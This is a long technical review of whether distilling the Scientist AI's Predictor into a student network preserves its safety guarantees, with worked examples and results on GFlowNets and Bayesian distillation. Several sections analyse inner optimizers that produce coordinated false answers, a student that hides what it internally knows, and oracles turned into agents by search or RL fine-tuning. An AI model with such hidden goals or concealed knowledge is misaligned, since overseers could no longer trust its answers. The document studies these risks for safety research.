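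An appendix uses a geometric argument instead of multiplication. In its simplest version, each question is one dimension, and a predictor's errors point in a random direction. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. On average, those 10,000 receive 1% of the squared error. If causing the harm requires 2% of the squared error to fall on them, the paper's formula puts the share of predictors that are dangerous below about 10^−850.

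The full version adds three corrections that increase the dangerous share:

ln(dangerous share) ≤ K_train + K_start + ln N − dΨ

K_train measures how strongly features that affect training, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous predictors. K_start measures how far the starting weights favour those predictors, and N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. The last term is the rarity from geometry, where d is roughly the number of questions and Ψ is the rarity each contributes. The authors warn that this rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss. This is a serious possibility because a network uses the same weights to answer related questions, so its errors on them tend to be correlated.

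### Replacing the posterior with a teacher

A student's loss measures its distance from the teacher, while danger still depends on the posterior. A student can therefore be dangerous because it copied a dangerous teacher or because it departed from a safe one:

P(dangerous student) ≤ P(dangerous teacher) + P(dangerous student and safe teacher)

The original theorem bounds the first term if the teacher satisfies the theorem's premises. Bounding the second term requires new values of R_shell and C_bad, calculated for loss bands around the teacher.

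These values are much worse if the teacher is only just safe. Suppose the teacher wrongly approves 9,990 of the chatbot's 10,000 critical replies. Only ten more errors would then make the student dangerous, and under the same independence assumption, the dangerous share rises from 10^−20,000 to 10^−20. The teacher therefore needs a wide safety margin over the whole period of use, since many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that even the exact posterior stays within the limit over that period.

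The student's starting distribution can also differ from the Predictor's. A student with random starting weights begins much as the original Predictor did, apart from any difference in size. But a developer who wants to save money will probably start from a pretrained language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model loses the mathematical guarantee, although he expects it to work reasonably well. A pretrained model has learned to continue text written by people with goals, so the share of dangerous networks near its starting point could be much larger. Only experiments can show how much of this difference remains after distillation.

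The theorem also requires that questions a shuffle exchanges have equal weights, and that questions about harm have a minimum weight. A transfer set taken from user logs would probably meet neither condition. Investors may ask how a share price could rise more often than how it could fall, and few people ask whether the answer they are about to receive will hurt someone.

Checkpoint selection is easy to overlook because it happens after training. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose a checkpoint using measurements on fixed data, such as calibration on stored questions. A company breaks the rule if it trains 20 students and releases the one whose users return most often, even if each training run followed the rule.

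Choosing one of 20 students multiplies the probability of getting a dangerous one by at most 20, because at worst the company picks a dangerous student whenever the 20 include one. If the company trains the next 20 students starting from the winner's weights, these factors can compound. After ten rounds, the limit is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, which is more than enough to offset dangerous students being as rare as one in 10¹².

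### When the student's loss inherits the symmetry

Suppose the teacher t is consequence-invariant and the transfer set gives equal weight to questions that a shuffle exchanges. Let q be a question together with a candidate answer, π(q) its weight, and d any measure of the mismatch between two probabilities. The student s has the loss

L(s) = Σ_q π(q) d(t(q), s(q))

The shuffled student gives the answer s(σq) to question q, so its loss is

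L(σs) = Σ_q π(q) d(t(q), s(σq)) = Σ_q π(σq) d(t(σq), s(σq)) = L(s)

The second expression follows from the symmetry of the weights and the teacher. The last step only reorders the sum, provided the shuffle maps the transfer set exactly onto itself. The matching loss is therefore consequence-invariant too, for any d, such as squared error or KL divergence.

A real teacher is only approximately symmetric. If its answers to a question and to the shuffled question differ by at most ε, and d is squared error, the losses of a student and its shuffled version differ by at most 2ε. Even so, the student with the lowest loss copies the teacher's asymmetry in full. If the teacher rates one of two equivalent outcomes a percentage point too likely, that student will too.

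A symmetric loss does not guarantee a symmetric update rule, because gradient descent changes weights, and the network's answers to two mirror-image questions may depend on those weights differently. In the number-line example, suppose the teacher gives a 60% chance of a step away from zero at both −3 and +3. The student's answer is a weight a at −3 and twice another weight, 2b, at +3. Both answers start at 50%, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and the learning rate is 0.1.

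After one update, the student answers 51% at −3 and 54% at +3. The factor of two doubles both the gradient on b and the effect of changing b, so the answer at +3 moves four times as far. Both answers eventually reach 60%. Until then the student is asymmetric, even though the teacher, the questions and the loss are all symmetric. Bengio and colleagues write that symmetric question weights satisfy their formal requirement automatically. This counterexample shows that such weights can make the loss symmetric while the training process remains asymmetric.

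The lopsidedness does not come from a reward for moving the marker in either direction. The example therefore meets the plain-language requirement, which forbids signals based on consequences, but breaks the formal one. The authors leave the exact relation between the two requirements to future work. A developer could build a network that treats mirror-image questions identically, but this is practical only for symmetries simple enough to write into the network's design.

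### A transfer set that covers only one side

Now suppose the teacher always gives a 50% chance of a step to the right, and the transfer set includes only positions to the right of zero. The student learns to answer 50% at those positions. The loss doesn't constrain its answers to the left of zero. Suppose it answers 70% there.

This student has a loss of zero. Its mirror image answers 50% on the left and 30% on the right, so its squared error is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 on every transfer question. The loss now differs between the two students, although nobody meant to favour a direction. In use, the first student's forecasts come true and push the marker right by an average of 0.4 steps per move. A marker starting at −20 takes about 50 moves on average to reach zero. An observer could easily conclude that the student has the goal of keeping the marker out of the negative numbers.

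Changing the effects of the forecasts would reveal whether the student has a goal. Suppose the probability published for "right" now becomes the marker's chance of going left, and the student has this information. A student that simply extrapolated badly could still publish 70%, and the marker would drift left. A student with the goal of moving the marker right would switch to 30%. An accurate predictor would publish 50%, the only forecast that would match the resulting chance of going right. Only the student that switches to 30% is goal-directed in the sense of the 2025 paper.

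The distinction between an error and a goal matters even though the marker moved the same way at first. An error does not adapt when operators add a check or change the setting, while a system with a goal may find another way to reach it. Under the theorem, though, an error and a goal are equally dangerous if they raise the probability of harm by the same amount.

Training did not push the student towards 70% on the left, since 30% would also have had a loss of zero. The student's answer depended on its starting weights and how it extrapolated. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered it critical that each question has only one valid answer, because any leeway could let a hidden agent influence the world. They were concerned about questions with impossible premises, for which the probability is undefined. An incomplete transfer set gives a student the same leeway on questions with possible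 premises.

### Students that practise on their own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher scores each step. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing actions. Training on its own answers lets the student learn to recover from mistakes that a teacher's answers would rarely contain.

A common choice of loss is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the steps of an answer:

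L(s) = E_{y∼s} [ Σ_k ln( s(y_k | y_<k) / t(y_k | y_<k) ) ]

Here y_k is step k of the answer, y_<k is everything before it, and the average is over answers the student writes. Minimizing this loss is the same as reinforcement learning with a reward of ln t − ln s at each step. An early step therefore gets credit for the later steps it makes possible.

For example, suppose an explanation can open in two ways, A and B, and the teacher chooses each half the time. After A, the student can match the teacher perfectly. After B, it always falls short by one nat. If the student opens with A with probability p, its loss is

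p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5) + (1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The student chooses A more often than the teacher does because A leads to text it can match. This is a small-scale version of the predictor that simplifies the world to predict it better.

The shift could affect safety. Suppose opening B mentions a toxic by-product and leads to an estimated risk of 10%, while opening A leads to an estimate of zero. Averaged over many explanations, the teacher's estimate is 5% and the student's is 2.7%.

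Fornasiere and colleagues require the training signal to be myopic, meaning it concerns only the accuracy of the present answer. Developers can make on-policy distillation myopic at each step by treating the text so far as fixed and training only the next step to match the teacher. In the example, the student then returns to 50%. Two projects that both use on-policy distillation can therefore give their students quite different incentives.

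A student that reports a single probability has no later steps to influence, so the problem hardly arises. It can return if the student's answers affect which questions come next. For example, if a guardrail student's verdicts change what an AI agent proposes, and the developers keep training the student on those proposals, the student's answers influence its future training questions. Bengio and colleagues say that training with on-policy interaction and feedback from its effects falls outside their analysis and brings back the pressure their design is meant to remove.

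### Inner optimizers

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the risk that training produces an inner optimizer, a network that itself searches for outputs that serve some objective, which can differ from the training loss. Training a student to match a goal-free teacher does not rule this out, because two students that give identical answers on the transfer set have the same loss, even if only one of them is an inner optimizer.

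Planning ability can make a predictor more accurate. For example, working out a burglar's best plan helps to forecast what the burglar will do. Doing this does not give the predictor the burglar's goals, but the same planning ability could in principle come to select the predictor's own answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors does not matter, because an inner optimizer still has to produce a coordinated pattern of false answers to cause serious harm. They argue that such patterns are rare in every loss band. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

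The weakness of this reply is that a single mechanism, an inner optimizer, could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate errors would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all occur. That chance depends on how often networks with a given loss contain an inner optimizer, and the theorem gives no estimate of this.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives two further reasons to doubt that hidden agendas would arise. The prior penalizes description length, so ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Planning would also use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. The prior applies to the theories that the world model generates, and ordinary distillation places no such prior on the student's weights. The limit on computation does carry over, and it should be tighter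 for a small student. But if the student already contains a planner for predicting people, using it for another purpose may take little extra computation.

Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, and Marcus Hutter published *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* in 2025. If the title's claim is right and extends to copying another AI, a student that really imitates a goal-free teacher should be about as safe as the teacher. Bengio is more worried about imitation of people, and told 80,000 Hours that language models inherit drives such as self-preservation from it. The two positions are compatible for distillation because the teacher is supposed to lack those drives. Neither establishes how the student behaves on questions where it fails to imitate the teacher.

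### Knowledge that the student does not report

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to make a model report what it internally represents as true. The Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by separating facts from attributed claims and giving its explanations in ordinary language.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. They argue that safety does not require a complete solution, because an inner optimizer would have to either reveal its plans in the explanations or produce the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare.

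Distillation can reintroduce a gap between what a model knows and what it answers. In the chemical example, the teacher had lost theory B and gave a 1% risk of harm, where the full posterior gave 9.9%. Suppose the student starts from a language model that has read reports supporting theory B. It may internally represent the hazard, but distillation trains it to answer 1%. The student has no goal that the low number serves, but it has learned to keep its answers separate from its knowledge, and its developers would see only that it matches the teacher closely. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers has no outside knowledge to suppress.

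If the developers remove the marks that separate facts from claims in the transfer set, a pretrained student may treat "Is this chemical safe?" as a question about what people usually say. Its answers could then match the teacher's only where common opinion is correct.

### Goals that come from the surrounding system

Even if the teacher is the right one, a student can learn from the wrong outputs. In the 2026 design, the software around the Predictor may take consequences into account, using explicit rules that people can audit. When several forecasts would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues allow the software to choose the safest. Suppose publishing an 80% chance that a bank will fail would cause a run and make 80% accurate, while publishing 5% would keep depositors calm and make 5% accurate. The software would publish 5% because it is the safer forecast.

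A student trained on published answers would learn to give low forecasts for disasters of this kind. The preference for avoiding bank runs, harmless in itself, would move from readable code into the student's weights. The derivation of the symmetric loss does not apply here, because the published answers were chosen for their effects. Developers can avoid the problem by training the student on the Predictor's unfiltered estimates of what would happen if each possible forecast were published.

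The same applies to withheld answers. A student that copies the guardrail's refusals learns a policy for preventing harm, which is useful in a guardrail, but its output is no longer a disinterested estimate. Another safeguard from 2025 is that the system keeps no memory between questions, because Bengio and colleagues consider persistent state necessary for pursuing a goal. A company that puts the student in a chat product and feeds it earlier conversations removes that safeguard without changing the student's weights.

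Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled the criticism that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask how likely each action is to achieve a goal and then take the best one. After distillation, this takes far fewer model calls. If an averaged answer takes 300 calls to the Predictor, comparing 10,000 actions takes three million calls, but only 10,000 with a one-pass student.

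Such a search also tends to select actions the student has misjudged. Suppose all 10,000 actions are equally good, and the student's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The top-ranked action will look nearly eight points better than it is, on average. If the student also estimates risk, the search will tend to select actions whose danger the student underestimates. This can happen even if the student has no goals, because the user supplies the goal of the search.

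Wiblin also raised the worry that a system unable to run experiments would be less capable than an agent. Bengio replied that a separate agentic layer could choose informative experiments under a guardrail, without changing the predictor. But a company under competitive pressure may prefer to fine-tune its student with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when tasks succeed. The training loss would then depend directly on outcomes in the world, so there would be no basis for assuming that the student shares its teacher's consequence-invariance.

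## Experiments on learned posterior samplers: how accurate the teacher is

A student that copies its teacher perfectly is only as accurate as the teacher, which here is a learned posterior sampler. Researchers can check a sampler directly only on problems small enough to compute the correct posterior. On these problems, samplers trained with the best methods come close to the correct probabilities. Samplers trained with other methods miss most of the plausible answers, though their training loss can still be low.

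### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

A GFlowNet builds an object one step at a time. In the wet lawn example, it starts with an empty theory, adds "rain" or "sprinkler", and then either stops or adds the other cause. Probability flows from the empty theory through partial theories to finished ones, and training should make the amount reaching each finished theory proportional to its score.

One common training objective, trajectory balance, requires the following for every route τ to a finished theory x:

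Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

R(x) is the score of theory x, and P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes route τ. P_B(τ | x) divides the score among the different routes to x. Z is the network's estimate, learned during training, of the sum of all scores. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so it is zero when they are equal.

In the lawn example, two routes lead to "rain and sprinkler", and each carries half of that outcome's 0.05 score. The flow through "rain" is therefore 0.20 + 0.025 = 0.225, and the flow through "sprinkler" is 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175. A perfectly trained network starts with rain 56.25% of the time (0.225 / 0.40). After choosing rain, it stops 88.9% of the time (0.20 / 0.225). It therefore returns "rain only" on half of all draws, which matches the posterior.

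The network usually trains on routes that it samples itself, with some random steps mixed in. Suppose it comes to start every route with rain, and Z settles at 0.225. The equation then holds on both routes that begin with rain, so the loss is zero on everything the network samples. But it never returns "sprinkler only", which has a posterior probability of 37.5%. A student trained on these samples would put the chance of wet pavement at 90%, when the correct answer is 60%.

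### Samplers on problems with known answers

In 2022, Tristan Deleu and colleagues used a GFlowNet to sample approximately from the posterior over causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without loops, so a computer can calculate the probability of each one and compare it with how often the sampler produces that graph. With ten variables, the number of graphs is far too large for that comparison. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), which covers this work at length, describes the method as a natural fit for graphs because they are discrete objects built from parts.

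*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods on an artificial problem with a known answer. The networks sample cells from a four-dimensional grid, with high scores near its 16 corners and almost none elsewhere. The researchers drew 100,000 samples from each trained network and added up the absolute differences between the sampled frequencies and the correct probabilities. The total ranges from 0, when the two distributions match, to 2, when they do not overlap.

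| Training method | Grid of 65,536 cells | Grid of 1,048,576 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler (calculated) | about 0.20 | about 0.62 |
| Stable GFlowNets | 0.276 | 0.663 |
| Detailed balance | 0.277 | 0.674 |
| Sub-trajectory balance | 0.270 | 0.682 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 0.295 | 0.747 |
| Flow matching | 0.847 | 1.875 |
| Trajectory balance | 1.420 | 1.875 |
| Weighted detailed balance | 1.883 | 1.926 |

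Even a perfect sampler would not score zero, because 100,000 draws are too few to measure tens of thousands of small probabilities precisely. On the larger grid, chance alone produces a score of about 0.62, so the best methods are nearly as good as this test can show.

Trajectory balance's 1.875 is the total for a sampler that covers one corner and misses the other 15. All five training runs gave this figure to three decimal places. Lei and colleagues also found fewer loss spikes on the larger grid than on the smaller one, because networks trained with trajectory balance or flow matching rarely visited a second corner, where their errors would have raised the loss.

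A second test used RNA sequences of 14 letters. Of the about 268 million possible sequences, 8,967 counted as distinct high-scoring solutions. The Adaptive Teacher method, which steers training towards routes with a high loss, found 5,397 of these solutions during training, but 100,000 draws from the finished network contained only 605. Lei and colleagues' method found 3,483 in training and drew 704 afterwards. Some of the drop may come from the limited number of draws, but a sampler can evidently find a good theory in training and still seldom return it later.

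In these tests, a sampler can find one cluster of solutions or all 16, depending on how it was trained. We can't infer from them how often a sampler would miss a good theory in a real scientific problem, where nobody knows how many good theories exist.

### Why a low loss can hide a missing theory

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved in October that a small loss implies an accurate sampler only if training covers the places where the sampler is wrong. For a sampler p and its target π, their bound is

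KL(p ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ p) ≤ c √(2 × coverage ratio × loss)

For trajectory balance, c is at most 2, and the loss here is half the average squared log-ratio. The coverage ratio is large when training rarely visits the routes where the sampler is wrong. With a loss of 0.0001 and a ratio of 1, the two divergences add up to at most 0.03 nats. With a ratio of 10,000, the limit is 2.8 nats, so a sampler could give a probability of 0.1% to a theory whose correct probability is 37.5%. The network that always starts with rain has an infinite ratio, so the theorem sets no limit on its divergences.

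If coverage is good, the bound on the error has a floor set by what the network can represent, and the part above the floor shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Halving that part takes four times as many steps. More steps in the same region do not improve coverage, which qualifies the claim by Bengio and colleagues that the Scientist AI's accuracy is limited only by computing power. They acknowledge the difficulty, comparing the search for theories to a visually impaired person's attempt to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter.

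Lei and colleagues derived a bound on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under two distributions. If the trajectory balance loss is at most c² on every route, the distance is at most 1 − exp(−2c), which is 18 percentage points for c = 0.1. The corresponding limit for detailed balance, which applies an equation to each step instead of each route, is 86 points for ten-step routes.

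Such a guarantee would be valuable for distillation because it also limits the sampler error in every averaged answer. If the distance is two percentage points, the average probability of harm is off by at most two percentage points. The error can be larger when a question includes new evidence that favours a theory the sampler draws too rarely.

Nobody can check every route in a large problem, so Lei and colleagues also give a version based on random checks. This version needs some draws from the correct distribution, but the sampler was supposed to provide those draws. For large problems they substitute the highest-scoring objects found so far. The resulting certificate covers those objects but not theories the search hasn't found.

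A learned sampler is most likely to miss theories that are hard to reach. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the network rarely samples such a theory, so training barely raises its probability, and the network continues to sample it rarely. According to *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), the work needed to find a missed solution grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps leading to it. If a theory consists of five statements and the network gives each a 1% chance, it takes ten billion draws on average to produce the theory once. A theory about an unfamiliar hazard could well be this hard to reach.

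Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Boosted GFlowNets* trains additional networks in sequence, each directed towards what the earlier ones missed.
- Malek, Laajil and colleagues, in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, use a helper network that looks for routes on which the main network has a high loss.
- *Avoid What You Know* (2026) addresses samplers that keep returning to regions they already fit well.

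*Mixture of GFlowNets* assumes that every network will miss something and tries to make several networks miss different things. Networks started independently can still settle on the same solutions, so agreement among several separately trained teachers is weak evidence that they have found all the plausible theories.

### How local errors spread

Even a sampler that reaches every theory can get the proportions wrong. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, calculated what happens if a network with a total flow F sends an excess δ into one partial theory:

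δ/(F + δ) × (1 − Σ π(x)) ≤ total variation ≤ δ/(F + δ) × (1 − min π(x))

The sum and the minimum run over the finished theories that can still follow from that partial theory. In the lawn example, suppose the network adds 0.10 to the flow through "rain". The distance from the correct posterior is then between 7.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on how the excess divides between "rain only" and "rain and sprinkler". The answer about the pavement rises from 60% to 66% however the excess divides. Errors near the start of a route can do the most damage because they affect more theories.

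Longer training cannot repair some of these errors. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a type of neural network that cannot tell certain graphs apart. da Silva and colleagues trained such a network to produce two final graphs with probabilities of 10% and 90%, but it produced each half the time throughout training. A version that could look ahead to the result of each step learned the correct proportions.

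They also found that a popular accuracy measure can be perfect even for bad samplers. It is the average score of a network's samples divided by the average that a correct sampler would achieve, capped at 100%. In the lawn example, a network that always returned "rain only" would get 100%, because that is the highest-scoring theory. In experiments on sets, multisets and DNA sequences, methods that provably sample from the wrong distribution got 100%, while ordinary trajectory balance, which learned the target distribution accurately, got between 81% and 97%.

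da Silva and colleagues' alternative compares the relative probabilities of objects within small random groups. On two tasks where they could calculate the true error, its correlation with that error was 0.99 and 0.90. The measure can still overlook a theory that never appears in any of the groups.

### One network for all questions

The Scientist AI needs a network that gives good probabilities for many different questions. This adds a source of error called the amortization gap, the accuracy lost by using one network for every case instead of fitting an answer to each case separately. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) expresses it as a difference between two divergences:

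amortization gap = KL(network's answer ‖ posterior) − KL(best individual fit ‖ posterior)

The second divergence, the approximation gap, remains even after fitting a distribution to each case individually, because the chosen family of distributions may be too simple to match the posterior. For example, if the best bell curve for a case is 1 nat from the posterior and the network's bell curve is 2.5 nats away, the approximation gap is 1 nat and the amortization gap is 1.5 nats.

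*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured both gaps in networks that describe images with a small set of hidden numbers. The network's encoder estimates the posterior over those numbers for each image. The two gaps were about equal on handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was larger on pictures of clothing and much larger on small colour photographs. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap.

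These results suggest that a fast student may lose the most accuracy on complicated questions, where the slow calculation is most useful. But they come from small image models, and the small transformers that Agarwal and colleagues tested came very close to known posteriors. The tutorial describes a compromise in which the network makes a first estimate and further computation refines it for each case. The Predictor's slow mode works similarly, and a student that replaced it would lose that refinement.

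### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Researchers have tested learned posteriors most broadly in the natural sciences, through simulation-based inference. They use a program that simulates a process, such as an epidemic, to infer the process's parameters from an observation. They draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator and train a network to estimate which parameters could have produced each result. This resembles the Scientist AI plan to train an inference machine on simulated worlds, except that these researchers already have the simulator.

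*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on seven problems, including particle collisions, predator-prey populations, and gravitational waves from merging black holes. The methods received between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Two were amortized, and the other five had to start again for each observation.

The correct posteriors were unknown, so the researchers measured coverage. A 95% credible region is the smallest set of parameter values to which the estimated posterior gives a total probability of 95%. If θ_i are the true parameters in test i and x_i is the simulated observation, then

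coverage = (1/n) × number of tests in which θ_i lies in the region estimated from x_i

Coverage below 95% means the regions are too small and the method is overconfident. Hermans and colleagues used at least 5,000 test cases for each amortized network, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points when coverage is near 95%. For the other methods they used 300, because each case needed a new round of inference. Even so, testing a non-amortized method on the common problems took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for an amortized one.

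Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small simulation budgets, but it sometimes persisted with large ones. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative, which is encouraging for a design based on amortized inference. Hermans and colleagues suggest that choosing new simulations based on earlier estimates can reinforce mistakes. If an estimate wrongly excludes some parameters, the method runs fewer simulations with them and so misses the evidence that would correct the mistake. GFlowNets lose hard-to-reach theories in much the same way.

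Coverage is an average, so good coverage does not guarantee that any single posterior is right. A network that returned the prior for every observation would have perfect coverage, like the student that answers "30%" every morning. The experiments also involved at most three inferred parameters and assumed that the simulator was correct. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse overconfidence with more parameters. A learned world model would add its own errors.

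The simplest remedy in the study was to average the posteriors of five networks trained independently on the same data. The ensemble consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, although some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the data did not always help, perhaps because each network then saw fewer distinct examples.

Developers can also recalibrate a network after training. If its 95% regions contain the truth in only 90% of tests and its 99% regions contain it in 95%, developers can use the 99% regions when they need 95% coverage. Some proposals instead change the training loss to favour caution, but the version that Hermans and colleagues discuss needs tuning for each problem. Other methods construct confidence sets with guaranteed coverage even when the network is poor.

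The problem is still open. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to the same experiments and calls perfect posteriors an unfeasible goal. It argues for the more realistic goal of avoiding overconfidence, because failing to exclude a false hypothesis does less harm than excluding a true one.

A wider posterior does not always make a guardrail safer. A cautious training method that spreads probability over additional harmless theories lowers the estimate of harm, as spurious theories did in the chemical example.

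### Theories written in language

The Scientist AI would need to sample theories expressed in sentences. In 2024, Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues took a step toward this by fine-tuning language models with a GFlowNet objective. They treated the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden variable and trained the model to sample it approximately from its posterior. They also used the method to fill in missing text. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists later applications to mathematical reasoning, puzzles and the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Most of these applications use GFlowNets to produce varied, high-scoring text, which a sampler can do without getting the probabilities right.

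*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that the outputs of such language models converge on nearly identical openings and are systematically too short or too long. The paper attributes these problems partly to scoring only finished texts during training and partly to training repeatedly on a tiny share of the possible texts. Its new method reduces both problems.

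Either failure would distort a posterior over theories. If every explanation sampled for a patient's symptoms starts by assuming an infection, the sampler may never propose poisoning. A length bias would interfere with the Scientist AI's prior against long descriptions. For example, if the prior halves a theory's probability for each additional bit but the sampler cuts it by only 40%, a theory ten bits longer than another would get about six times the relative weight that the prior gives it.

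Measuring these distortions is hard because nobody can list all the theories that could be written in English and compute their probabilities. Several wordings can also express the same theory. If a sampler treats ten equally long wordings of one theory as ten separate theories, that theory gets ten times the weight of an equally good theory with only one wording.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues left open how these methods would scale to networks the size of the leading AI models. Their 2026 paper makes its accuracy claims for the limit of infinite data and computation and does not cover corrections for finite training. They also assume that statements about what is true will explain the data better than statements about what people say, and that this distinction will carry over to new subjects, but they say experiments must validate these premises. The existing language-model experiments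 are only a partial guide, since they fine-tune models already trained on human text, whereas the Predictor is supposed to start from random weights.

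## Experiments on students that copy a teacher's probabilities

The closest precedents for the Scientist AI use Bayesian teachers, which average over many explanations of the data. A student can choose nearly the same answers as an average of thousands of networks, using a single calculation. In experiments, the student's probabilities degrade more than its choice of answers, especially on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions.

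### One network in place of ten thousand

In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) distilled the posterior predictive of a neural network. Each "theory" is one setting of the network's weights. They sampled these settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step of ordinary training. The noise keeps the weights moving, so over time they visit settings roughly in proportion to each setting's posterior probability.

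The teacher and student train side by side. In each round, the teacher's weights take one noisy step. The algorithm then generates new inputs, computes the teacher's probabilities for them using its current weights, and moves the student's probabilities slightly towards the teacher's. Over many rounds, the student approaches the average of the teacher's probabilities, though it never trains on that average directly. The algorithm doesn't have to store the teacher's earlier weights, and the new inputs don't need correct labels.

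The first experiment used 20 points in a plane, divided into two classes. The reference posterior came from 20,000 samples drawn with a slower, more reliable method. An ordinary network with 40 parameters had a KL divergence of 0.246 from the reference, while an average over about 1,000 sampled networks had a divergence of 0.007. A student with 40 parameters reached 0.031. Widening its single hidden layer, for a total of 400 parameters, reduced the divergence to 0.014, and a student with two hidden layers and only 140 parameters reached 0.009.

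On handwritten digits, the teacher averaged about 10,000 networks with 500,000 parameters each, and the student was a single network of the same size.

| | Wrong answers | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.54% | 0.061 |
| Bayesian teacher | 1.27% | 0.042 |
| Student | 1.31% | 0.050 |

The student kept about 86% of the teacher's improvement in accuracy but only 57% of its improvement in logarithmic loss, which also depends on the predicted probabilities. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the shortfall.

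### Why equal size is not enough

Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020), in *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with harder images. The student again had the same architecture as each network in the teacher's average. On small colour photographs, the teacher's loss was 0.671 and the student's was 0.932. An average over many networks can be a more complicated function than any one of them, so a student the size of one network may be too small to represent it.

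The gap between teacher and student was largest when square masks hid a moderate part of each handwritten digit. Without masks, the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one digit, and with very large masks it gives all ten digits about the same probability. Both patterns are easy to copy. With moderate masks, the teacher's uncertainty varies from image to image, and the student has to learn that variation. Borderline safety decisions are probably more like these moderately masked digits than like either extreme.

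Making the student larger lowered its loss considerably. With masks over 29% of the image, the student of equal size had a loss of 0.469, and one with about 6.6 times as many parameters had a loss of 0.30. The larger student still needed far less computation than the teacher, which averaged over roughly 100,000 networks. For the Scientist AI, this suggests that developers can avoid most of the computation that averaging requires without making the student small.

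Both studies used networks that are tiny by current standards. Morad and colleagues tested Bayesian teachers on larger image classifiers in 2026, along with the theory described earlier. They bound the distance between the student's weights after t training steps, θ_t, and the best weights, θ*:

E‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − αμ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² + 2ασ/μ

Here α is the learning rate, μ describes how steeply the loss rises around the optimum, and σ is the noise that remains in the updates once the student has reached the optimum. If αμ is 0.01, the first term halves about every 69 steps. The second term is a floor that more steps cannot lower. Halving the learning rate halves the floor but doubles the number of steps needed to shrink the first term. If the teacher's probabilities are exact, σ is zero and the floor disappears. The theory also allows a learning rate twice as high in that case.

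Twelve pairs of teachers and students learned to sort photographs into 100 classes. In every pair, students of Bayesian teachers were more accurate than students of ordinary teachers. In the pair with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one, but its student was 4.27 points more accurate. A method that needs less computation, which turns a trained network into an approximately Bayesian one, made the teacher in that pair 0.58 points less accurate but still improved its student by about three points.

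These gains suggest that students benefit from a teacher's probabilities even when its top answers are no better. Late in training, the accuracy of students with Bayesian teachers also fluctuated up to 30% less. But the comparison measured accuracy and stability, so it does not show how well calibrated the students were.

### A negotiator that states its beliefs

Two language-model studies from 2026 come closer to the Scientist AI, because their students write probabilities or hypotheses as text. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) uses conversations in which two people divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person has a private ranking of the three items, and there are six possible rankings.

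The teacher uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to rate how well the conversation fits each order. A separate calculation turns these ratings into six posterior probabilities, one for each order. The teacher then lists every possible division of the packages and chooses the one with the highest sum of its own gain and the other person's expected gain. The student, built on the same language model, learned to write the six probabilities, then a type of action, any offer, and a message.

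Cui and Lin scored the probabilities on 1,054 turns from 150 new conversations, using the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/6) Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the person's true order and 0 for the other five, and lower scores are better.

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian teacher | 0.085 |
| Student | 0.114 |
| Equal probability for all six orders | 0.139 |
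| Model trained directly on the true orders | 0.163 |
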